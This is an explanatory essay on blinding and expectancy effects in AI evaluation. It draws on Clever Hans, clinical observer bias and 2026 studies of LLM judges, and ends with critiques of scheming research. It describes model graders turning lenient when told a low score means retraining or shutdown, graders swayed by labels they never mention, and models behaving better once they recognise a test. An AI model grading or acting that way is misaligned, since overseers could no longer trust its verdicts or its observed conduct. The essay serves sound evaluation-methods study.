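# Blinding and experimenter expectancy in grading and auditing AI models

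## What blinding is and what it protects against

Blinding means withholding information from participants, graders, investigators or analysts that could influence what they do or report. In a drug trial, patients are blinded if they don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and the doctors who judge recovery are blinded if they don't know which patients got which. Physicists blind their data analysis, and orchestras hold auditions behind a curtain. AI safety research needs blinding too, because much of it consists of people or other AI models reading what a model wrote and deciding whether it was honest, harmful or deceptive. These readers often know beforehand which answer their colleagues expect.

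Blinding protects against the expectancy effect, which is a change in a finding caused by what the researcher expects. The researcher's expectations can reach the subject through cues and change its behavior. They can also change only how the behavior is recorded or scored, which is called observer bias. These two problems need different remedies.

### Clever Hans

Around 1904, a horse named Hans drew crowds in Berlin by tapping out answers to questions with his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, would ask him for a sum, a date or the number of a musical tone. Hans also appeared to read, and to spell using a table of letters. Von Osten charged no admission and seemed to believe completely in the horse's abilities. In September 1904, a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks and found none.

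Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then investigated how the horse did it. As he describes in *Clever Hans*, he asked the horse questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner did know, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or a strange setting. When only Hans could see a card with a numeral on it, he tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 trials. When the questioner also knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98 percent of 42. In one run with von Osten asking, Hans tapped fourteen times for an 8 and eight times for a 4 when von Osten didn't know the number, but tapped both correctly when he did. To test arithmetic, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing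 the answers.

The horse was watching the questioner. In trials with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 2 of 35 trials when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 percent of 56 trials when he could. Pfungst eventually found that the questioners were cueing him involuntarily. They bent slightly forward after posing a problem, which started the tapping, and their heads came up in a tiny jerk when the taps reached the expected number, which stopped it.

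The horse Clever Hans really did tap eight times, and a sceptic would have recorded the same number as an enthusiast. This was an expectancy effect without observer bias, so blinding the record-keeper would have changed nothing. The questioner had to be blinded, and even that was not always enough. In a series of questions on calendar dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right, and the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to have known those four answers. Hans stopped succeeding when the questions moved to more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out either.

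Critics later raised the same objection to research on language in apes, and by then psychologists had begun to study the effect of the questioner's expectations directly. In an experiment published in 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve students five rats each to run through a simple maze. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be bright at mazes, and the other half that theirs came from a dull strain. In fact the rats were ordinary and the labels were arbitrary. The "bright" rats still got better scores, and the students who ran them reported handling them more gently. Gentler handling may well have helped the rats learn. But the students also kept the scores, so the result alone does not show how much of the gap came from the rats' performance and how much from biased scoring. Rosenthal found a similar pattern when human subjects rated how successful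 the people in a set of portraits looked. Experimenters who expected high ratings got higher ones. His later classroom study with Lenore Jacobson, in which teachers' expectations seemed to raise pupils' test scores, drew heavy criticism of its measurements and remains contested.

### How large observer bias is

The rat experiment shows that expectation can change a result. The best numbers on how much it changes the judgment of trained professionals come from medicine, where some trials have two sets of assessors judge the same outcome, one that knows which patients received the treatment and one that does not.

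Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, compared blinded and unblinded assessors' verdicts in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The verdicts were yes-or-no and mostly required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded verdicts and another from the unblinded ones. The odds ratio is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds of failure in the control group, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. The unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one averaged 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that the verdicts of assessors who knew which patients had been treated gave odds ratios 36 percent lower on average, exaggerating the treatment's benefit.

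In the median trial, changing the verdict on 3 percent of the patients would have removed the bias. To see how so few verdicts can matter, suppose 20 of 100 treated patients fail to recover, against 30 of 100 controls. The odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (30/70), or 0.58. If a hopeful assessor records six of the treated failures as recoveries, which is 3 percent of all 200 patients, the ratio falls about 35 percent, to (14/86) ÷ (30/70), or 0.38.

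The unblinded assessors were too generous to both groups, but more so to the treated patients. They recorded 35 percent fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18 percent fewer in the control groups. Blinded and unblinded assessors still agreed on 78 percent of patients in the median trial. High agreement between graders can therefore occur alongside a badly skewed comparison, which should concern anyone who cites agreement rates as evidence that a set of grades is reliable.

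The bias does not always favor the new treatment. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) reviewed 18 trials that measured the time until an event, such as the worsening of a disease. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 27 percent on average. Four others compared an oral drug with the same drug given intravenously, which was the established method. In those trials, unblinded assessors favored the intravenous version by a comparable amount, though the confidence interval for that estimate just includes zero bias. The direction of the bias depends on what the assessor expects, and an outsider cannot safely guess it.

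Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), a group that included Hróbjartsson, found serious evidence on the other side. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials of the same treatments, across 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, the average ratio of estimated effects between unblinded and blinded trials was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. This shows no sign of exaggeration on average, and the interval excludes an average bias of 36 percent in these trials.

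Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments within one trial holds the patients constant, so it gives better evidence that knowing the label changes the verdict than comparing separate trials does. Trials that blind their assessors may differ from those that do not in size, care and much else, and these differences can hide or imitate a bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review, assigns moderate certainty to within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes and low certainty to comparisons between trials. But trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors are atypical, and their individual results varied enormously. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their 36 percent figure as a correction factor. It seems fair to treat the existence of observer bias as well established and its typical size, even in medicine, as an open question. Moustgaard and colleagues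 recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard until someone repeats their study.

### Four parties to blind

Medical papers often describe a trial as "double-blind", a term that Moustgaard and colleagues call ambiguous because it doesn't specify who was blinded. Naming the blinded parties removes the ambiguity, and each party in a trial has a counterpart in AI research.

| Party | In a clinical trial | In AI research | What to withhold |
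|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The model under test | That a test is under way, or what result the researchers expect |
| Grader | The assessor who judges recovery | The person or program that scores the model's output | Which model wrote the text, and under what conditions |
| Investigator | The clinician who treats and questions the patient | The researcher who writes the prompts and probes the model | Whether the model has a flaw, and which one |
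| Analyst | The statistician | Whoever turns the scores into a finding | Which set of scores belongs to which model |

In AI research, the grader is often itself an AI. A model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model used to score or classify outputs. It has no career at stake, but its scores can depend on anything in its prompt, so a prompt that names the author of an answer unblinds it. It may grade a single answer or a whole transcript, which is the record of prompts, reasoning, actions and replies from one run of a model.

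Long records are hard to blind because their content can reveal the withheld fact. Unblinding occurs when a grader learns or guesses the withheld information, and it is a constant problem in trials of psychotherapy. O’Keeffe (2026) notes in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* that patients asked not to disclose their treatment give it away by mentioning ideas they picked up in therapy. A model's writing style can similarly reveal its identity to a grader who knows the models well. Of the 52 trials in O’Keeffe's review, 44 reported blinded assessors, but only 27 of those described how they kept the assessors blind.

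Some trials check whether blinding held by asking assessors to guess who got the treatment. A known weakness of this check is that an assessor who sees a patient doing well may guess "treated" for that reason alone, even if the blinding held. Likewise, a grader who correctly picks out the tampered model may have seen a sign of its origin, or may only have noticed that it behaved badly, which is what graders are asked to look for.

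Blinding the investigator matters most in audits, where a researcher questions a model at length and each prompt depends on the last reply. To test whether audits work, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They use them in an auditing game, where one team prepares the models and another, which isn't told what was done to them, tries to find out. If investigators know that there is a flaw, they can be sure that a clean report is wrong, even if they don't know which flaw to look for. "Nothing here" can be a right answer, and researchers can count false alarms, only if some of the models might be benign controls without the planted flaw.

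It is easy to forget to blind the analyst, who decides which runs to drop as faulty, where to set the threshold for "deceptive", and which of several summary figures to report. If the analyst can see which choice favors the hypothesis, careful grading will not help much. Physicists commonly fix their analysis before they see the result. Post-hoc analysis, done after the investigators have learned the right answer, can still find something true, but it is weak evidence that they would have found it without that knowledge.

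The comparison with medical trials fits least well when it comes to blinding the subject. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients who know their treatment exaggerate its effect by 0.56 standard deviations when they report their own outcomes. Blinding hides only which treatment these patients get, and all of them know they are in a trial. With an AI model, researchers may need to hide the test itself, because they want to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. A model that recognizes a test is unblinded, and if it behaves better as a result, even perfectly blinded graders will score its behavior accurately but draw the wrong conclusion about how it behaves outside the test.

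### Five points where expectation enters

A researcher's expectations can influence a study of a model at five points: designing the prompt, choosing what to show, scoring, interpreting the results, and deciding when to stop. The prompt is the closest equivalent to the questioner's nod, because it can cue the model to give the expected answer. A researcher who suspects that a model will scheme may write a scenario that strongly invites scheming. If the model then schemes, its behavior reflects the scenario as much as the model itself.

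Expectations can also influence which results researchers show, because a study may produce thousands of transcripts and print three. Pfungst's rule against this was to record results at once and count all of them, including those that disagreed with the majority. The clinical figures apply most directly to scoring, since a few generous verdicts among many can decide the outcome of a comparison.

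Correctly recorded scores can still be misinterpreted. Before the large blinders were used, von Osten had supplied a pair so small that in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72 percent of those doubtful trials, but in only 24 percent of the 25 trials in which he clearly could not see the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as "not seen", which raised the success rate for that category to about 53 percent and made it seem that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

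Bias in deciding when to stop is harder to notice, since a decision to carry on leaves little trace in the published result. A behavior that turns up by chance in one run out of 100 has a 95 percent chance of turning up at least once in 300 runs, so a researcher who keeps sampling until it appears will find it in almost any model. An auditor who stops investigating once a suspicion seems confirmed has the same problem. Even Pfungst's procedure left a little room for this bias. He repeated a series whenever someone doubted the number of taps, and people presumably doubt a count more readily when it surprises them, though he adds that such repeats were not frequent.

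### Scoring the same text twice

AI researchers can have exactly the same output graded more than once, which is harder to arrange in medicine or animal psychology. A horse cannot give the same answer twice, so Pfungst had to alternate his conditions over many trials and compare the totals. Doctors can examine the same patient twice, but the patient may have changed in between, or one assessor may see the wound and the other a photograph of it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues listed five such complications, and each of their 21 trials had at least one. Psychotherapy researchers have come closer. In two of the trials that O'Keeffe reviewed, they recorded the assessment interviews so that if an assessor became unblinded, a new one could rate the recording with the revealing passages masked.

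A model's output is fixed text, so a researcher can have the same text graded twice, once labeled "written by model A" and once labeled "written by model B". If s(x, A) and s(x, B) are the scores of text x under the two labels, the effect of the label is the average of s(x, A) − s(x, B) over all the texts. Length, style, quality and subject matter cancel because they are the same in both gradings. Relabeling experiments on model graders use this method to measure label effects.

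The method works particularly well with model graders. A person who has scored an essay remembers it, so with human graders the researcher needs two groups, assigned at random. A model grader started afresh has no memory of the first scoring, so it can score the same text under both labels. Because its scores vary from run to run, the researcher should also score some texts twice under the same label to measure that variation.

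The subtraction isolates only the effect on scoring. If a leading prompt produced the text, or if someone picked it out of a thousand because it looked sinister, both versions share that history, so its effect cancels out. The method doesn't work for an audit, because what the investigator believes shapes the next prompt and therefore the text itself. Measuring the effect of that belief requires rerunning the audit with investigators who hold a different one.

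## Model graders told who wrote an answer or what is at stake

A model grader's prompt often contains more than the text to be scored. It may name the model that wrote the text, repeat a score from an earlier round, or explain what will happen to a model that does badly. In 2026, several groups tested such additions by having graders score the same text with and without them. Most of the graders responded to information that had no bearing on quality, but the size of the response varied widely. In one large study, naming the authors slightly reduced a bias that it might have been expected to increase.

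### Labels that say "your own"

The best-known bias of model graders is self-preference, the tendency to favor text that the grader produced. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, and it may recognize its own prose even when nobody names the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to avoid both problems.

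Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a list of 200 ready-made story constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing one story, and did this 30 times, which produced 300 selections in total. The same ten models then graded the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, how far the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Every sentence in the selections came from the list rather than from the models, so no grader could recognize its own phrasing.

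In the first round, every grader scored all 300 selections three times without any information about who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. To find out how much of this was self-preference, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates one effect across all the data while giving each grader, and each thing it grades, a baseline of its own:

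score = β₀ + β_S · self + u_grader + u_selector + u_selection

Here "self" is 1 if the grader made the selection and 0 otherwise. The term u_grader accounts for graders that mark harshly or generously, u_selector for models that make better or worse selections, and u_selection for repeated scores of the same selection. β_S measures self-preference after these adjustments.

With all ten graders, β_S was 0.18 points. But two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything similar marks, and excluding them reduced β_S to 0.003. A version that kept all ten and let the effect differ between graders again gave 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect varied a good deal from grader to grader. The blind round therefore gives no good evidence of a general self-preference, but some graders may well favor their own selections and others may well mark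 them down.

The second round added labels. For each grader, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the grader's own selections and one by another model. The grader had scored the two almost equally when blind, within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each criterion. The grader then saw each selection on its own, sometimes described as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had really made it. No label named a particular model, so the reputation of a name could not influence the score. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 gradings, with these average scores:

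| Who made the selection | Labeled "your own" | Labeled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

A second mixed-effects model separates the label from the truth:

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + u_grader + u_selection

"Label" is 1 if the prompt presents the selection as the grader's own, and "actual" is 1 if it really is. The "your own" label (β_L) adds 0.43 to the score of another model's selection, raising it from 4.48 when correctly labeled to 4.91. True authorship (β_A) adds only 0.02. The interaction term (β_LA) is −0.01, so the label did not have a larger effect when it was true. Only the label effect was distinguishable from zero. β_A was expected to be small because the pairs contained selections that the grader had already scored alike.

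All ten graders gave selections higher scores when they were labeled "your own" than when they were labeled "another language model". Compared with their blind scores, six graders both raised the selections labeled as their own and lowered the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised those labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered those labeled as another model's. The comparisons with blind scores are less reliable than the comparison between the two labels, because the blind prompt had no opening sentence about authorship, and adding any sentence might change the scores.

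Choosing story constraints is an unusual task with no right answers, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled round with 90 full-length research proposals by the same ten models. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Because the label shifted scores in different directions, subtracting a constant would not safely correct for it.

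### Why hiding the names is not enough

The obvious remedy is to remove the names. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in medicine. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions that practicing American doctors had submitted to an online service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The graders saw the answers in random order, without names, and with an instruction not to try to identify who wrote them.

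To allow for the fact that some models write better answers, Ansari and colleagues compared different graders' rankings of the same answer. For the answer by model j to question q, they calculated

D = (average rank from the seven other graders) − (rank from model j itself)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means that a model placed its own answer higher than the others did. For example, if the other seven models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, D is 2. D averaged 1.22 places over all questions, with a 95 percent interval from 1.18 to 1.26. The average was positive for all eight models, including the two Qwen models, which ranked last overall. It ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

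Ansari and colleagues then revealed each answer's author on 200 randomly chosen questions. On those questions, self-preference fell from 1.240 places with the names hidden to 1.15 with the names visible, a change of −0.094 (interval −0.148 to −0.040), or about 8 percent.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why this result seems to contradict the effect of the "your own" label. A grader that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer may not recognize the name as its own, and so would not favor the answer for that reason. The medical answers were also ordinary prose, so a grader could have inferred much of the same information from the writing, whereas in the story task only the label suggested authorship. D also does not measure the effect of a name's reputation. If seeing "Claude Opus 5" led every grader to move that model's answer up one place, both terms in the formula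 would fall by one and D would stay the same. The medical study shows that names did not increase self-preference, but they may still have changed the rankings.

The more important result for blinding is the 1.24 places that remained when the names were hidden. Removing a name doesn't change the length, layout, vocabulary or choice of evidence, all of which differ between models. Even the story selections, which contained no writing by the models, could often be traced to the model that made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the others identified the right model 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing.

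A grader can favor its own work without recognizing it. A model that considers a thorough list of treatment options the mark of a good medical answer will write such lists and reward them when it grades. Blinding would not remove this preference, because the model would be applying the same standard to writing and grading rather than responding to authorship. The rankings alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart. They also don't show that the authoring model's ranking is wrong, because a planned review by physicians, who would not know which model wrote each answer, was still incomplete. The story experiment counts somewhat against the shared-standard explanation, since a model should also have favored its own taste in story constraints, and on average the graders did not.

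Rewriting every answer in a neutral style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, hides more than deleting names does, but it may change the content. Another option is to use graders that did not write any of the answers. A different model from the same company is probably a poor choice. Ansari and colleagues found that the two graders from a model family ranked their family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. They caution that this average includes each answer's own author, but if the other grader in the family had shown no preference, including it should have roughly halved the figure.

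A grader can also appear to favor its own answers by rank but not by score. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict grader can prefer its own answers and still give them low scores, so the scores alone would make Terra look biased against itself.

### Question types and invented sources

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested whether naming an answer's author affects grades more when the question has no clear right answer. They used 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven graders scored stored answers by three models, with and without the author's name. Pardasani and Singh report negligible effects on factual questions and larger ones on political questions. For example, on questions about the contest over computer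 chips, the grader GLM 5.1 gave 7 more points to answers by the Indian model Sarvam M when the author was named.

The full results support this contrast only weakly. Each half of the study compared 18 pairings of a grader with an author. One pairing in the factual half and two in the other half were significant at p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one in each half. The smallest of these p-values, 0.0042, is above the cutoff of about 0.0028 set by a standard correction for 18 comparisons. The striking political results come from smaller subdivisions, such as one with nine questions. The printed formula for the gap also subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, which is the reverse of the order implied in the text. Pardasani and Singh call their study a pilot, and its results are best treated as a reason to run a larger study.

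Pardasani and Singh also propose a way to prove that grading was blind. The grader first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its score on a blockchain, then learns who wrote the answer, and then reveals the score, which anyone can check against the fingerprint. This would stop an evaluator from claiming blindness after the fact, but they acknowledge that a grader could still recognize an author's style.

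Older graders also responded to invented descriptions of an author. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, pairs of answers with made-up labels and then swapped the labels. The graders tended to prefer answers labeled expert, followed by human, language model and unknown. When one answer was dated 1950 and the other 2025, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 points on creative writing. Five of the six graders responded more to the date on factual questions than on creative ones, even though factual questions have right answers. However, a date can be a sensible clue to whether a factual answer is current, so it is more relevant than the other labels.

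The graders also gave a short reason for each choice, but they rarely mentioned the labels. The rate of mention for labels about an answer's source was typically zero and seldom above 2 percent. Researchers who rely on a grader's explanations to detect a label's influence would usually miss it.

### Scores from an earlier round

Many automated systems send rejected text back for revision and then grade the new version, often with the old score still in the prompt. The old score may act as an anchor, pulling the new one toward it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that 25 percent of African countries belonged to the United Nations, while those who had seen it stop at 65 estimated 45 percent.

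Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight model graders score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another added that the text was a revision. The last also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight graders gave statistically detectably lower scores with the last prompt than with the first. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 with GPT-4.1, but barely changed with Llama 3.1 8B. The share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

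The experiment had 185,271 valid gradings, but Kapetanovic and colleagues based their uncertainty estimates on the 20 texts. Grading one text thousands of times gives a precise result for that text but reveals little about others. The effect was close to zero for code review, at −0.05 points, and ranged from −0.28 to −0.34 for creative writing, summaries and, once again, factual answers.

It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the original sense. In a closer test with one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when shown an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to learning that an earlier attempt had failed, and not to the number. With a summary, however, its new score rose by about 0.27 for each additional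 point in the earlier score.

A second test used real messages that people had classified as compliant with a company's rules, drifting from them, or prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3 percent when it did. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. These results are more worrying than a shift in scores because a second grader is often used to catch the first one's mistakes.

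Telling the grader to ignore the earlier result helped in one test but not in another. With the 219 messages, a warning removed the measured loss of accuracy. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the same warning on only one summary, and the earlier score still lowered the new one by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on whether the grader follows an instruction.

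### What the verdict will cause

A grader's prompt can also include the consequences of its verdict. A safety team might mention that a low score will send a model back for retraining. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether such information makes graders more lenient. They assembled 1,520 fixed responses to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, two test sets of harmful or manipulative requests, and MT-Bench, a test set of ordinary questions. The responses were split equally among sound answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals, and openly harmful texts from existing collections.

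Three graders marked every response as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The baseline instructions described the grader only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added a passage about one consequence of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. Grading 1,520 responses this way produced 18,240 judgments.

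The main measure was the verdict shift, the change in the percentage of responses marked unsafe:

ΔV = (100 / N) × Σ (v_framed − v_baseline)

For each of the N responses, v is 1 if the grader marks it unsafe and 0 if it marks it safe. A negative verdict shift, ΔV, means the framing made the grader more lenient. The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, when it judged the subtly harmful answers to HarmBench prompts. It marked 33.1 percent of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3 percent when told that high-scoring models would reach millions of users, a shift of −9.8 points. Gupta and colleagues had expected this framing to make graders stricter, because passing a dangerous model would then do more harm.

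Their case for a general effect rests on 72 such comparisons, one for each combination of grader (three), framing (three), type of response (four), and either HarmBench or WildGuard. They report that 58 of the 72 showed a shift of zero or below, and that chance would produce so many less than once in a thousand times. Their detailed results instead put the count at 56, with 46 comparisons moving toward leniency and 10 not moving. The other 16 moved toward strictness.

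The test counts those 10 unmoved cells as evidence of leniency, although a framing with no effect would also leave cells unmoved. It also treats the 72 cells as independent, but the three framings share one baseline. If a grader happened to mark unusually many responses unsafe in the baseline run, all three framings would look lenient. Averaging the three framings that share a baseline leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 lean toward leniency, 5 toward strictness and 2 neither way. A split favoring leniency this strongly would occur by chance a little less than 1 percent of the time. Even this figure somewhat overstates the evidence for leniency, because all three graders judged the same texts.

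There is probably some leniency in these data, but it is smaller and less consistent than the headline figure suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each combination of grader and framing, but the 72 cells in their detailed results average only about −1.6, with −2.7 for HarmBench and −0.5 for WildGuard. The count leaves out MT-Bench, where all three framings made all three graders more likely to mark refusals as unsafe, though one of these shifts was tiny and one grader judged only about ten refusals under each framing.

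The design also lacks a control for the added text. The baseline instructions were a single short sentence, while each of the others added a passage marked as important context. A passage of similar length on a neutral topic would have shown whether verdicts changed because of the stakes or only because of the extra text. The extra text is hard to rule out as the cause, because the promise of wide release and the threat of shutdown shifted verdicts in the same direction.

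The other missing control is a second run of the baseline. Of the three graders, only the one with the −9.8 point shift ran with a setting that makes its output vary between runs. If 15 percent of its verdicts on 150 responses differed between two identical runs, chance alone would typically shift the total by about 3 points in either direction. A drop of 9.8 points would still be unusual, but chance could explain many of the smaller shifts.

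In a related experiment, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave model graders records of AI agents' actions and a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators checked. They also ran each original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed without rewording, and subtracted that background rate from the rate of change after rewording. With small commercial models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the background rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the same rewording produced no excess changes.

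That last result is a reason not to apply the findings of Gupta and colleagues to current graders. They tested three open models from 2024 and early 2025 and none of the leading commercial systems. Only a new experiment can show whether a stronger grader would respond less to a stray sentence about consequences, or more because it is better at interpreting it.

Gupta and colleagues also claim that the bias does not appear in a grader's written reasoning. They searched what the reasoning model wrote before each verdict for terms such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "consequence". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments, although their detailed results cover only about 3,460. A keyword search cannot rule out that the stakes entered the reasoning, because a grader could write "a harsh mark would be unfair to this model" without using any of the search terms.

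The count of exactly zero is also odd, because the list included "production" and "permanently", which would be expected to appear by chance in thousands of discussions of drugs, weapons and injuries. The search may not have processed the reasoning text correctly, which would be easy to check by running it on a few passages that plainly discuss the stakes. Marioriyad and colleagues found that graders seldom mention the labels that sway them, so the stakes could plausibly influence graders without being mentioned. But those graders wrote brief justifications, not long chains of reasoning.

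### Finding and removing a leak

Researchers sometimes unblind a grader by accident. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, found that this had happened in their own study and measured the effect. They were testing whether AI models that can interpret images attribute intentions to others as people do. In one task, nine models described what was happening in frames from short animations of two moving triangles. Most people describe some of these animations in terms of motives, such as one triangle coaxing or mocking the other.

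Three other models scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5, and how well it fitted the animation, from 0 to 3. Code numbers hid which model had written each description. Zhang and colleagues then compared the scores with published averages for groups of people, including typical adults and autistic adults.

When they audited the graders' prompt, they found an expected score for each animation, taken from those same published averages. For an animation about motives, the expected intention score was 4 or 5. The comparison between the models and the human average was therefore partly circular, because the graders had been given that average before scoring.

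Zhang and colleagues had the same three graders rescore the same descriptions with the same criteria, but without the expected scores. For the animations about motives, the average intention score fell from 2.46 to 2.31 and the average fit score from 0.97 to 0.94. Typical adults average 4.3 for intention and 1.7 for fit. The main finding still held: the models attribute less intention than typical adults and score closer to the autistic group. Showing the graders the expected scores had moved the models' scores toward those of typical adults, which made this finding look slightly weaker than it was.

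Zhang and colleagues had kept the original outputs, so they could repair the leak without rerunning the models under test. The repair changed the average intention score but left the median at 2.0. They also used the median to check whether graders favored models from their own companies, and found no change when they excluded gradings of same-company models. But the median was too coarse to show the effect of the leak, so it may also have missed favoritism.

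The repaired prompt was still not fully blind, so Zhang and colleagues avoid calling their design "double-blind". The graders still saw the type of animation being described and a one-sentence summary of its plot. The human raters in the original psychological research had the same information, so removing it would have made the comparison with people less direct. But a grader that has read that the large triangle is coaxing the small one out of a box may find coaxing in a vague description where a grader without the summary would not.

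## Reading transcripts for scheming: the comparison with ape language research

Unlike an essay grader, who only has to judge the text, someone who reads a transcript for scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) also has to judge what the model was trying to do. A reader who expects scheming may see it in an ordinary mistake. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on scheming was repeating the errors of psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. All twelve researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

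### Washoe, Koko and Nim

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the NASA space program, and began teaching her American Sign Language. They raised her like a child, and she learned 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which suggested that she could combine words to express something new. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, reported that Koko knew more than 1,000 signs and invented combinations for unfamiliar objects. In 1978 Patterson declared that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man".

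Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was also hopeful at first. He named his chimp Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and imagined taking Nim to Africa as an interpreter. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. When he replayed the videos and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right ones, much as Clever Hans's questioners had cued the horse. A written list of Nim's signs would not have shown this, because it would have left out what the trainers did.

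Terrace also considered a simpler explanation, that the chimps might have learned only that a rapid string of signs for food or tickles brought the reward sooner. Nim's best-known "sentence" consisted of 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange, with little or no grammar. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders abandoned the field.

When Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, she may have been naming it, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Her teachers recorded the most impressive combinations without working out how often two signs would fit the scene by chance.

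### The case against the scheming studies

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the evidence for scheming in AI models was too weak to support strong claims either way, because it relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, tested no clear theory, and described models in terms that assumed intent. They do not claim that models cannot scheme, and they add that these criticisms do not apply to every paper. They also suspect that researchers have a motive to overinterpret the evidence, because most people who study scheming are worried about it and many belong to one close-knit community.

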